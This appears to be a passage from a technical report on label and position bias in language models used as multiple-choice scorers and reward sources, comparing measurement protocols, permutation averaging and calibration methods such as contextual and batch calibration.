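When every correct answer was placed at A, llama-30B outscored gpt-3.5-turbo, which had been 14 points ahead on the original questions. The favored letter differed between models, even between sizes of one family trained on the same data, so a scorer's bias cannot be inferred from related models. Within one model, the preferences were moderately similar across subjects. Adding worked examples to the prompt could change them, as with llama-30B, which avoided C with no examples and favored it with five.

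Changes to the prompt had little effect. On MMLU, gpt-3.5-turbo had a recall spread of 5.5 points. The spread was 6.1 when the model was told that the options were in random order and to consider them without bias, and 4.5 when it was asked to reason step by step. It was 3.8 with the digits 1 to 4 as labels and 8.1 with letters in parentheses.

### Labels or positions

Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to try to separate label bias from position bias. In the first, they shuffled the letters, for example to B, D, A, C. Each letter then appeared in every position, so any remaining difference in recall between letters had to come from the letters themselves. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, which left only position bias.

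| gpt-3.5-turbo | Recall spread, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Recall spread, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling hardly changed the spread, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Across all 20 models, removing them reduced the spread on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

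Some models still had a sizable bias after the option letters were removed. On MMLU, the spread fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 points for llama-30B and from 6.7 to 6.1 for falcon-40B. For llama-2-13B it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 on MMLU and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC, perhaps because the model's label bias and position bias had partly canceled out. For the open models, removing the letters also changed the scoring method, from the probability of an option's letter to the length-normalized probability of its whole text. The second method has errors of its own, and some of the drop in selection bias may come from the switch.

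At about the same time, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka offered a competing explanation: order matters when a model is uncertain between its leading answers and a bias toward certain positions decides its choice. Zheng and colleagues objected that this work covered only GPT-4 and InstructGPT and never varied the letters separately, so it could not rule out label bias.

Later evidence gives position a larger role. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) changed the labels and the order separately. They measured consistency, the share of arrangements in which the model gives its most common answer. On all three of their multiple-choice tests, consistency was slightly lower when only the order changed than when only the labels changed. It was 80.5% against 83.8% on a short version of MMLU, and 91.9% against 95.6% on ARC-Challenge.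 The gap was much wider in one test of pairwise judging, at 45.5% against 79.0%. But they had already trained the model, a Llama-3.1-8B, to resist reordering, so the results describe the bias left after that training and may not hold for an ordinary scorer.

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the option letters were removed. In that task, letters seem to reduce a preference for the first position. The result is consistent with the increase in llama-2-13B, although writing a question is a different task from answering one.

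Surveys of which answer a model favors cannot separate the effect of letters from the effect of position when the letters always come in order. *SCOPE* (2025) found that the ChatGPT and LLaMA models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first of four options most often, and that Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models avoided D. Any of these patterns could come from letters, positions or both, so a developer who needs to know which one affects a particular scorer has to vary them separately.

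### Causes inside the model

Guda and colleagues explain how the order of options can affect a model's output. A language model adds information about each token's position when it computes *attention*, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Reordering the options keeps the same words but changes their positions, which changes the attention scores and the output. This does not explain why one model favors the first position and another the last, or why a model would favor a particular letter wherever it appears.

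Methods that remove the bias by changing the model's internals offer some clues about where it arises. Bias Node Pruning, described by Guda and colleagues, finds a direction in the last layer's activations that is associated with the bias and deletes the output weights that interact with it most. Another method, UniBias, switches off particular attention heads and parts of the feed-forward layers. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues applied UniBias to Llama-3.1-8B, consistency over all 24 option orders rose from 68.9% to 76.5% on the short MMLU and from 40.0% to 56.1% on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions. This shows that identifiable components cause part of the bias in that model. In Qwen3-8B the effect was smaller on both tests, and in one set of pairwise judgments consistency fell from 73.8% to 45.9%. The relevant components evidently differ between models or also serve other functions.

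It is still unclear why training produces these preferences. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues looked for a pattern within model families and found none. They suspect that a mix of training data, the order of that data, model size and training settings causes them.

### How large the bias is now

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the answer-moving experiment on MMLU using recent models with extended reasoning turned off. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. For comparison, the gap in 2023 was 27 points for llama-30B and 13 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

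| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model was more biased than the rest, but the direct answers show no steady trend with size among the larger models. Qwen3-235B, for example, had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B. These results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased. Reasoning before answering made a clearer difference than model size, although GPT-5.2 had its largest gap when it reasoned after five worked examples. A reward computed from the first token corresponds most closely to the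 columns for direct answers, where gaps of 6 to 12 points are still common.

The bias can be much larger in languages other than English. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic, compared with 3.6 and 2.9 in English. If the agent's task or its descriptions are not in English, measurements on English questions don't show how large the bias will be.

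Ok and colleagues measured letter probabilities directly in 41 open models from Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2 and three other families. On tests with at least three options, the average gap between the best and worst letter was 16.7 points. In the eight models tested on all 24 orders of four options, the answers to 47% of questions flipped at least once. Small models and base models raised these averages, and instruction-tuned versions usually flipped less. Even so, a developer who picks an open model as a scorer should expect order to matter until a test shows otherwise.

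Random variation complicates the measurement for the newest commercial models, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions, repeating them with the options in the same order and in a different order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the order was the same and 1.6% when it differed. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6 Luna. Reordering had an effect clearly beyond chance only in GPT-6 Luna. Its flip rate over four orders was 34%, and a developer who had not repeated any prompts might have attributed all of that to order.

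The results for reasoning models are mixed. Li and colleagues describe them as nearly immune, but they tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 with extended reasoning, and V4 had little bias to begin with. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that changing the option order or the answer's position usually shifted reasoning models' scores by more than 5 points on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Question difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency on GPQA from 40.0% to 53.9%, which is still far from stable, while picking answers at random would give a consistency of a little over a third.

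### Where the model is unsure

Selection bias has the most influence on questions where the model's confidence is low. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo's top probability averaged 0.46 on questions where correcting for label preference changed its answer, compared with 0.86 over all questions. The new answer had usually ranked second before the correction.

The pattern persists in later models. Ok and colleagues measured the gap in probability between the top two options in a single order. When they compared a question whose answer flipped with option order to one whose answer stayed the same, the flipping question had the smaller gap about 85% of the time in a typical model and test. The figure was still 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the result is not just due to accurate models flipping less.

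Option order can affect a model's answers even to questions that people find easy. Ok and colleagues report that Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose A in all four rotations of the options when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three rotations, "heat" still received between 32% and 44% of the probability, close behind the option at A. A reward based on these probabilities would reflect some of the model's knowledge of the right answer, which its choice alone would not show.

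The same arithmetic determines how much the bias distorts a reward. Suppose that a favorable position adds 0.8 to an option's log-odds. If P(good) was 0.50, it rises to 0.69, and the reward P(good) − P(bad) rises by 0.38. If P(good) was already 0.95, it rises to 0.98, and the reward rises by 0.05. The same bias in log-odds therefore changes the reward about seven times as much when P(good) starts at 0.50 as when it starts at 0.95. If the reward is the log-odds, the error is 0.8 in both cases.

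Consistency also falls from easier tests to harder ones. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B's consistency before any correction at 97% on ARC-Challenge, 86% on the short MMLU and 60% on GPQA. A low flip rate on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will judge borderline moves consistently, and even consistent answers can be wrong.

### A test for a reward

The test should use states that the agent will be rewarded for, not exam questions. The sample should include states from before, during and after training, because an untrained agent wanders almost at random and a trained one keeps to a few routes. States from the same episode resemble one another, so it is best to take only one or two from each. If only a handful of prompts determine the reward, as in Choi and colleagues' island experiment, the developer can test all of them.

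Borderline states deserve extra attention. A developer can score a few thousand states once in the default order, then test two groups in several orders: 400 states chosen at random and the 200 with the smallest gap between the two most probable options. The developer should report the groups separately, because the second group will overstate the flip rate in ordinary use. People should also judge some states from each group to catch answers that are the same in every order but wrong.

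The standard error of a flip rate p measured on n independent states is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 20% of 400 states flip, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. With 100 states, it would be about 8. If none of 300 states flips, a true rate of up to about 1% is still plausible.

The choice of orders depends on the number of options and on the purpose of the test.

| Options | Arrangements to test | Prompts per state |
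|---|---|---|
| Two, total effect | both orders, letters in sequence | 2 |
| Two, separating labels from positions | both orders, each with both letterings | 4 |
| Three | all orders | 6 |
| Four, screening | the four rotations of the list and its reversal | 5 |
| Four, final check | all orders | 24 |

With four prompts per state, the developer can estimate both biases from the log-odds, using the same comparisons as for the invented scorer at the start of this report. The prompts give two estimates of position bias, one for each lettering, and two of label bias, one for each order. In a real scorer the two estimates of each bias may differ, in which case the biases interact and a single correction for each will not be exact. Letters out of sequence are also unusual, and they lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the total effect is best measured with the letters in their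 normal order.

With four options, the rotations put every option in every position once, but they miss some flips. Ok and colleagues found a flip rate of 38% with four rotations and 47% with all 24 orders, but both ranked the models almost identically, so rotations are good enough for choosing between scorers. Rotations also keep most neighboring options in the same sequence, which is why Zheng, Yuan and colleagues added the reversed list to their training set. In a test, adding the reversed order helps to find flips, but the skew should come from the rotations alone, because the fifth order upsets the balance that the formula requires.

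If the scorer reasons first or runs behind a commercial interface, the developer should also send one of the prompts twice and compare the changes from repetition with the changes from reordering. Finding no significant difference does not establish that order has no important effect, because the sample may have been too small. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, in that case 2 points of accuracy.

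For a reward, the margin should be in units of reward and small compared with the differences the agent has to learn. The toy scorer fails this requirement. Averaged over both orders, moving away from the water earns 0.50 and moving next to it earns 0.00. But if the order varies from one prompt to the next, the move next to the water can earn more (0.30 with "good" listed first) than the move away from it (0.20 with "good" listed second).

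## Averaging over option orders

If a scorer favors whichever option is listed as A, a developer can ask the same question twice, once with "good" as A and once with "good" as B, and average the results, so that each option gets the favored position once. This is the simplest form of *permutation averaging*. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers or changing the model, but it adds at least one scorer call for every state.

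### Procedure and cost

For n options, the developer writes the prompt in m different orders, keeping the labels in their normal sequence. Each label's probability goes to the option that had that label, and an option's score is its mean over the orders:

S(option i) = (1/m) Σ_π P(label of option i in order π | prompt in order π).

Zheng and colleagues used this formula as a baseline and compared two sets of orders. The full set contains all n! orders. The cyclic set contains only the n rotations of the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), so each option gets each label once. Other sets of n orders with this property worked about equally well. Across their 20 models, cyclic averaging reduced the spread of recall on MMLU by 8.7 points on average and raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

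A pairwise judge has only two orders to average over. Lee and colleagues averaged their judge's preferences over both and trained a reward model on the results. The judging is done before reinforcement learning starts, so the second call does not slow the agent's training. When a scorer supplies the reward directly, each extra order adds a call every time a reward is computed during training.

Rating scales are harder to balance. Reversing a list of scores from 1 to 5 leaves 3 in the middle, so a bias toward the middle position remains. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) therefore rotates the scores until each has appeared equally often in every position. However, rotation produces odd scales, such as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. In the largest test of their system for reading decisions from open models, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*AnyJev Technical Report*, 2026) left ordered scales in their natural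 order.

The next table shows the compute required for a hypothetical agent that needs scores for 512 new states per training step. The description and question take 600 tokens, and each option adds 15.

| Options | Orders | Scorer calls per training step | Tokens per state | Tokens per state with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | both | 1,024 | 1,260 | 660 |
| 4 | 4 cyclic | 2,048 | 2,640 | 840 |
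| 4 | all 24 | 12,288 | 15,840 | 2,040 |
| 10 | 10 cyclic | 5,120 | 7,500 | 2,100 |

Ten options in every order would take 3,628,800 calls for a single state.

Caching works because a language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the description comes first and the options last, the model can process the description once and reuse the results for every order. With Q tokens before the options, O tokens of options and k orders, the share of tokens saved is

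(k − 1) × Q / (k × (Q + O)).

Guda and colleagues used this method with three small models on four tests. It cut tokens by 36% to 55% and running time by 84% to 95%. The reduction in time was probably larger because they also ran the orders together as a batch. Most developers don't need special code for this, because standard serving software already provides caching. Zhang and colleagues packed all the orders into one pass, which ran 5.9 times as fast as separate calls but only 1.2 times as fast as that caching.

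Caching helps less if the scorer reasons before it answers, because the reasoning comes after the options and the scorer has to write it again for each order. If only a few descriptions are possible, the developer can store the finished scores. A version of the island task with "good" and "bad" in a list would need eight calls in total, two for each of the four distances from water.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

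The formula above averages probabilities. One can instead average log-odds and convert the result back to a probability, which can give a different value.

Suppose the content of a question favors option X over option Y by 2:1, and the scorer has a label prior of 3:1 for A over B. When X is labeled A, the two ratios multiply to give X odds of 6:1, or a probability of 6/7 (0.857). When X is labeled B, the prior favors Y, so the odds for X are 2:3 and its probability is 0.400. Without the label prior, X would get 0.667 in both orders.

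| Label prior for A | P(X), X at A | P(X), X at B | Mean of probabilities | Mean of log-odds, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3:1 | 0.857 | 0.400 | 0.629 | 0.667 |
| 9:1 | 0.947 | 0.182 | 0.565 | 0.667 |

The plain mean is too low because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The 3:1 prior raises X's probability by 0.190 when X is at A and lowers it by 0.267 when X is at B, so the two errors do not cancel. On the log-odds scale, the prior adds log 3 in one order and subtracts log 3 in the other. The mean log-odds are therefore (log 6 + log(2/3)) / 2 = log 2, which matches the content's 2:1 odds.

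With more than two options, the developer averages each option's log-probability over the orders, exponentiates the averages, and rescales the results to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this removes the bias exactly if the logit of option i at position j is c_i + b_j, where c is the effect of content and b the effect of the label and position. In a cyclic set of orders, each option appears once in every position, so the b terms add up to the same total for every option and cancel in the rescaling. The bias may differ from state to state, because the correction is computed separately for each state.

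*BayesBench* (2026) proves the same result for the plain mean, assuming instead that each position adds a fixed amount to the probability itself. This can be a fair approximation when all the probabilities are moderate, but it cannot hold near 0 or 1. For example, a position that adds 0.2 to a probability of 0.5 cannot add 0.2 to one of 0.95.

One extreme value can dominate the log-odds mean. If X gets 0.9999 in one order and 0.30 in the other, the plain mean is 0.65 and the log-odds mean is 0.985, even though Y got the higher probability in one of the two orders. A recorded probability of zero makes the log-odds infinite. Zeros can be recorded when a commercial interface returns only the most probable tokens, so the developer should set a lower limit on the probabilities. With two options and two orders, the developer also cannot test the additive assumption, because the two measurements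 determine c and b exactly. With three options in all six orders, the developer can fit the sum c_i + b_j and measure the remaining errors.

### Why the size of the score matters

With two options, the plain mean still ranks the option favored by the content first, however strong the label prior is. Let s be the function that turns log-odds into a probability. X has the scores s(c + b) and s(c − b), and it wins if they add up to more than 1. Because 1 − s(c − b) = s(b − c), this happens exactly when c + b > b − c, that is, when c is positive.

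That is enough for a multiple-choice test but not for a reward, which also depends on the size of the gap. In the example, P(X) − P(Y) should be 0.333, but the plain mean gives 0.257 with the 3:1 prior and 0.129 with the 9:1 prior. If each move also carries a penalty of 0.2, a reward of 0.257 makes the move worthwhile but a reward of 0.129 does not.

The plain mean can even rank two states in the wrong order if the bias is stronger in one of them. Suppose the content favors "good" by 2:1 for one move, where the label prior is 9:1, and by only 1.5:1 for another, where there is no label prior. The plain mean gives the better move 0.565 and the worse one 0.600. "Good" still has the higher mean probability in each question, so a test score would not reveal the wrong ranking.

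A reward model trained on averaged preferences inherits the same compression. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 0.667 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.69 between the two candidates, a target of 0.629 to 0.53, and a target of 0.565 to 0.26. Lee and colleagues' comparison of their judge with human raters cannot detect this compression, because they first rounded each preference to a choice of winner.

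With three or more options, taking the arithmetic mean of each option's probability over a cyclic set of orders can rank the wrong option first. In an invented example, the content alone gives X 0.50, Y 0.45 and Z 0.05, and the label prior for A, B and C is 1:3:9.

| Options at A, B, C | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.217 | 0.587 | 0.196 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.882 | 0.088 | 0.029 |
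| Z, X, Y | 0.268 | 0.723 | 0.009 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.456 | 0.466 | 0.078 |
| Mean of log-probabilities, rescaled | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |

Y comes later than X in two of the three orders, and the later labels are stronger. Using all six orders would give X the higher average again, because each order would be paired with one in which X and Y swap places.

### What averaging does to real scores

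*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) measured the effect of averaging over four cyclic option orders, using the plain mean, on two small models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average probability of the top option fell from 0.914 to 0.797, accuracy rose by 4 points, and calibration error fell from 24.0 to 8.4 points. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average probability of the top option fell from 0.676 to 0.579, accuracy rose by 5 points, and calibration error fell from 18.2 to 3.2 points. Much of the models' confidence under a single order was evidently unjustified.

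Some of the flattening may still be excessive. In the 3:1 example, the top option's probability is 0.857 in one order and 0.600 in the other, an average of 0.729. The correct value is 0.667, so most of the drop to 0.629 is justified and the rest comes from using the plain mean.

The log-odds mean removes less overconfidence. When Zhang and colleagues used it on 46,320 decisions, calibration error fell from 7.0 to 4.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B but only from 19.8 to 19.1 for Qwen3-32B. The two sets of results come from different models and tests, so they are not directly comparable. But the log-odds mean aims to recover the probabilities the scorer would give without the order effect, and those can be overconfident too. Dividing all the log-odds by one constant, fitted on 100 to 500 judged examples, is a separate remedy that reduced calibration error from 22 to 9 points on a 20-option test of banking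 questions.

Averaging also changes some answers that had a fairly high probability. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues found that cyclic averaging changed 15.1% of answers on MMLU, compared with 4.0% for PriDe, a method that estimates the label prior in advance. The changed answers had an average probability of 0.63 before averaging. Of the changes, 43% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 29% did the reverse. A developer who switches to averaging partway through training can therefore expect some rewards that looked clearly positive or negative to change sign.

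The gain in accuracy depends on the number of options. On two 20-option tasks, averaging raised the accuracy of all 11 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, by an average of 7.2 points on one task and 5.9 on the other. On a benchmark with an average of 3.6 options per question, the change was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In four cases where they scored every order separately, averaging never beat the best single order but beat the worst by 3.5 to 9.3 points, so it mainly protects a developer from having chosen a bad order.

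Averaging over option orders does not fully remove the effect of order. After averaging over a cyclic set of 20 options, reversing the list still changed 13.8% of answers on one task and 18.3% on the other, compared with about 33% without averaging. If the additive assumption held exactly, no answers would have changed. Khan and colleagues found the same with four options, where the answers from one cyclic set and from its reversal differed on 15% of questions for the larger model and 19% for the smaller. They compared three ways of combining the orders and found little difference in accuracy, but averaging log-probabilities left the fewest changed answers in all eight settings where the model still worked.

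Some of the order bias left after averaging over rotations comes from each option's neighbors, which rotation mostly leaves unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by blocking the model from using one option's text when processing another. Accuracy on an 18-option task fell from 63% to 4%, below chance, so the model evidently needs to compare the options. Zhang and colleagues also suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them. The score is then the same however the user lists the options, but it still reflects any preference the model has for the sorted arrangement.

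Two options have only two possible orders, so averaging over both always gives a flip rate of zero, which is therefore no evidence that the reward is accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured a drop from 18% to 0% on a two-option task, but accuracy improved in only three of the seven models where it changed.

### Fewer orders, or one at random

If a full cyclic set takes too much compute, the developer can use part of one. In Khan and colleagues' models, adding a second order raised accuracy by 3.5 and 3.2 points, compared with 5.3 and 3.8 points for using all four. But with two orders, each option appears under only two of the four labels, so part of the bias stays in the score.

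Zhang and colleagues instead stop early when one option is far enough ahead. On an 18-option task, they needed 7.3 orders on average, scored 2.2 times as many cases per second, and reached the same answer as the full set of orders 98.7% of the time. A more careful choice of the stopping point raised the average to 10.6 orders. This rule only preserves which option wins. If a state stops after two orders, its score keeps most of its bias, so the method suits classification better than rewards.

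Another way to make room for extra orders is to store the model's weights with fewer bits, so that each pass reads less data. In Khan and colleagues' test, two passes with 6-bit weights read 78% as much weight data as one pass with 16-bit weights and were 3 to 4 points more accurate. At 4 bits, the smaller model chose A 78% of the time. A single pass with more bits was at least as accurate as several 4-bit passes that together read a similar amount of weight data.

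Picking one order at random for each query takes the least compute. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how language models alter the messages they relay, shuffles its answer choices because running every order would be impractical. If all orders are equally likely, the expected score equals the plain mean over all orders. In the 3:1 example, the reward is 0.714 half the time and −0.200 the other half. Its average is 0.257, the same as when both orders are run, and its standard deviation is 0.457.

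An agent that returns to the same state 100 times averages out most of this noise, which reduces the standard error to about 0.05. But the average converges to 0.257 instead of the correct 0.333. If the reward is the log-odds, its expected value is correct, though each individual reward is off by log 3, or about 1.1. How much this noise harms learning depends on the training method.

Random ordering doesn't average out order bias if the developer stores a state's score and reuses it, because the error from the first order drawn becomes permanent for that state. The same problem affects an agent that writes text, since each response usually gets one score and never appears again. Shuffling also doesn't reduce the bias in a single answer. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the options in their tests once, they found no consistent change in selection bias.

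### Errors that survive every order

Averaging preserves anything that is the same in all the prompts, including a mistaken judgment such as associating the water's edge with pleasant places. It can also make such errors harder to notice, because the answers become more consistent. Khan and colleagues cite a finding by Ok and colleagues that part of the drop in flips after averaging can come from models settling on the same wrong option.

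Averaging over orders also doesn't remove the effect of the question's wording, which is the same in every order. Lee and colleagues averaged both orders throughout, yet their judge's agreement with human raters on summaries ranged from 69.8% to 78.0%, depending on the instructions, the number of worked examples and whether the judge reasoned first. To average over wording as well, the developer has to write several versions of the question and score each one in every order, which multiplies the number of scoring runs again.

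Preferences between answer words are the hardest to detect. Suppose the content is neutral but the scorer favors the word "good" over "bad" by 2:1, whichever letter labels it. Neither kind of averaging separates this preference from the content, and the log-odds mean is 0.667, the same as for a 2:1 judgment based on the content. The same happens when the words themselves are the labels. Zhang and colleagues report that their models gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No" whatever the input. To correct for such a preference, a developer needs a separate estimate of how strongly the scorer favors each word when there is nothing to judge.

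## Estimating and removing the default preference among labels

Suppose that a scorer gives "good" a probability of 0.67 and "bad" 0.33 even when the prompt describes no move at all. A developer can estimate this label prior once, divide every later score by it and rescale:

corrected P(option i) = (P(i) / prior(i)) / Σ_j (P(j) / prior(j)).

Suppose the prior odds favor "good" by 2:1, and a real move gets a probability of 0.80 for "good", which is odds of 4:1. Dividing by the prior odds gives corrected odds of 2:1, or a probability of about 0.67. Once the developer has the prior, each state needs only one scorer call, while permutation averaging needs one for every order.

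Dividing by the prior subtracts the same amount from every state's log-odds, here log 2, or 0.69. With two options and one fixed prompt, it therefore preserves the ranking of moves, but it changes which moves earn a positive reward and how far apart the rewards are. Several methods use this division and differ mainly in how they estimate the prior.

### Prompts with nothing to judge

Contextual calibration keeps the instructions and worked examples but replaces the case to be judged with content-free text, such as "N/A". In Zhao and colleagues' film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.62 when the review was "N/A". With 0.62 as the prior, a review that GPT-3 rates "Positive" with probability 0.75 has a corrected probability of 0.65.

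The result depends on which empty text the developer uses. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the inputs tested, on film reviews with one worked example and on news topics with none.

| Content-free input | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| Empty text | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
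| A string of random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Average of "N/A", empty text and a mask symbol | 79.0 | 66.5 |

Correcting with any of the inputs was better than not correcting, but the gain on film reviews ranged from under 3 points to almost 13, depending on the input. Zhao and colleagues used the three-input average in all their main experiments. Their largest gain was almost 38 points, when the largest GPT-3 model sorted texts into 14 topics with no examples.

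*SCOPE* uses a similar null prompt but needs no probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that return only text. The prompt tells the model to choose one of several options made of random letters, and *SCOPE* counts how often the model picks each position over thousands of calls. The options have no labels, so the counts measure position bias alone. *SCOPE* then places the correct answer at position i with a probability proportional to 1/p_i, where p_i is the model's rate of choosing that position, instead of dividing by the counts. This overcorrects somewhat. A model that only guesses and picks the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time would be right on 19% of questions, below the 25% expected by chance. The placement requires knowing the correct answer, so it suits tests and not rewards, but a developer could still use the counts as a prior.

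All of these estimates assume that the empty prompt favors no answer, but sometimes it favors one. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) describes a case from QNLI, a test in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were replaced with "N/A", the model favored "entailment", apparently because the two texts matched. Dividing by that prior lowered the accuracy of Google's small PaLM 2-S model from 81% to 57%. A prompt that describes a robot's position before and after a move could fail in the same way, since "N/A" for both positions looks as if the robot didn't move.

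*LAMPO* (2024) raises the related objection that "neutral" and "non-hate" are sensible answers to an empty text. The island prompt of Choi and colleagues has a "Neutral" label. Suppose "N/A" gives Neutral 0.7, Good 0.2 and Bad 0.1, and a real move gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After division and renormalization, Neutral falls to 0.26, Good rises to 0.45 and Bad triples to 0.30, although the scorer originally gave Neutral the highest probability.

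In more recent models, the benefit depends on the kind of question. Bhatt and Ivanova found that contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B model by 7 to 12 points on yes/no and entailment questions, but lowered it by 10 to 14 points on lettered MMLU questions. The instruction-tuned model gained less on yes/no and entailment questions and lost under 2 points on MMLU.

### Random words from the task

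The typical vocabulary of a task can bias a model toward one label, even when the content of an input doesn't support it. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, give the example of medical notes, whose usual words are associated with "sick" more than "healthy". They also tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on tweets labeled "neutral" or "hate". The model had no preference between the labels when given random English words, but it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets, though the two classes were nearly balanced. A prior estimated from the input "N/A" misses this effect because "N/A" contains none of the task's vocabulary.

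Their remedy, domain-context calibration, pools the words of the unlabeled inputs and draws random texts of average length from the pool. The prior is the average over 20 such texts:

prior(i) = (1/20) Σ_t P(i | random text t).

On three tweet tasks (hate, irony and offensive language), GPT-3 with eight examples had an average F1 score of 47.4 out of 100 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration, which uses "N/A", and 61.8 with domain-context calibration, which uses random words. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. For an instruction-tuned GPT-3 also given task instructions, the scores were 64.1, 56.7 and 68.1, so contextual calibration lowered the score while domain-context calibration still raised it.

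When answer probabilities are used as rewards, domain-context calibration may remove knowledge as well as bias. Random words from the island task would include "robot" and "water", and if these make a scorer favor "bad", the cause is the same association that makes it useful. After the correction, moves close to the water still score lower than moves far from it. But if every reachable square is dangerous, the correction removes that judgment along with the bias. The random words can also form accidental relations with each other. On QNLI, where the prompt has two slots for text, Zhou and colleagues found that domain-context calibration cut PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 81% to 66%.

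### Averages over real inputs

Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs by averaging the scores of real ones. For M inputs x, the prior satisfies

log prior(i) = (1/M) Σ_x log P(i | x) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every label. The scores already exist, so the correction needs no extra calls. Zhou and colleagues report that about 10 inputs gave good results. For inputs that arrive in batches, they keep a running estimate in which each new batch counts as much as each earlier one. The table compares the methods by accuracy in percent, with one worked example per class.

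| Correction | PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 77.8 | 56.9 |
| Domain-context | 65.0 | 76.9 | 65.6 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 81.1 | 82.5 |

The batch average contains both the label preference and the average judgment of the inputs, and the method subtracts both. If every move in a batch is good, even an unbiased scorer's corrected log-odds average zero, and moves slightly worse than the rest get negative rewards. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the correction by an adjustable strength, fitted on labeled examples. With 128 examples per class, this version raised average accuracy by 1 point. A strength below 1 would preserve some of a real imbalance, but choosing it requires labeled examples.

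Bhatt and Ivanova's Response Bias Correction uses a calibration set of questions with known answers, in which each label is correct equally often. It computes each label's mean log-probability over the set and subtracts that mean from the label's score on all other questions. Results were stable with 100 calibration questions, and using up to 1,000 added little. On a set of reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had 59.0% accuracy before correction. Contextual calibration added 11.8 points, batch calibration 26.5 and Response Bias Correction 28.9. On MMLU, where the model's label preference was weaker, batch calibration and Response Bias Correction raised or lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

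Even a balanced set doesn't fully separate a scorer's default preference from its judgment. Suppose a scorer gives good moves log-odds of +1 and bad moves −3. The mean over a balanced set is −1, and subtracting it gives +2 and −2. The scorer may have a default preference for "bad", or the bad moves may have been more clearly bad than the good ones were good. The difference hardly matters for a classifier, but if the reward is the probability of "good" minus the probability of "bad", it determines whether an ordinary good move earns 0.46 or 0.76.

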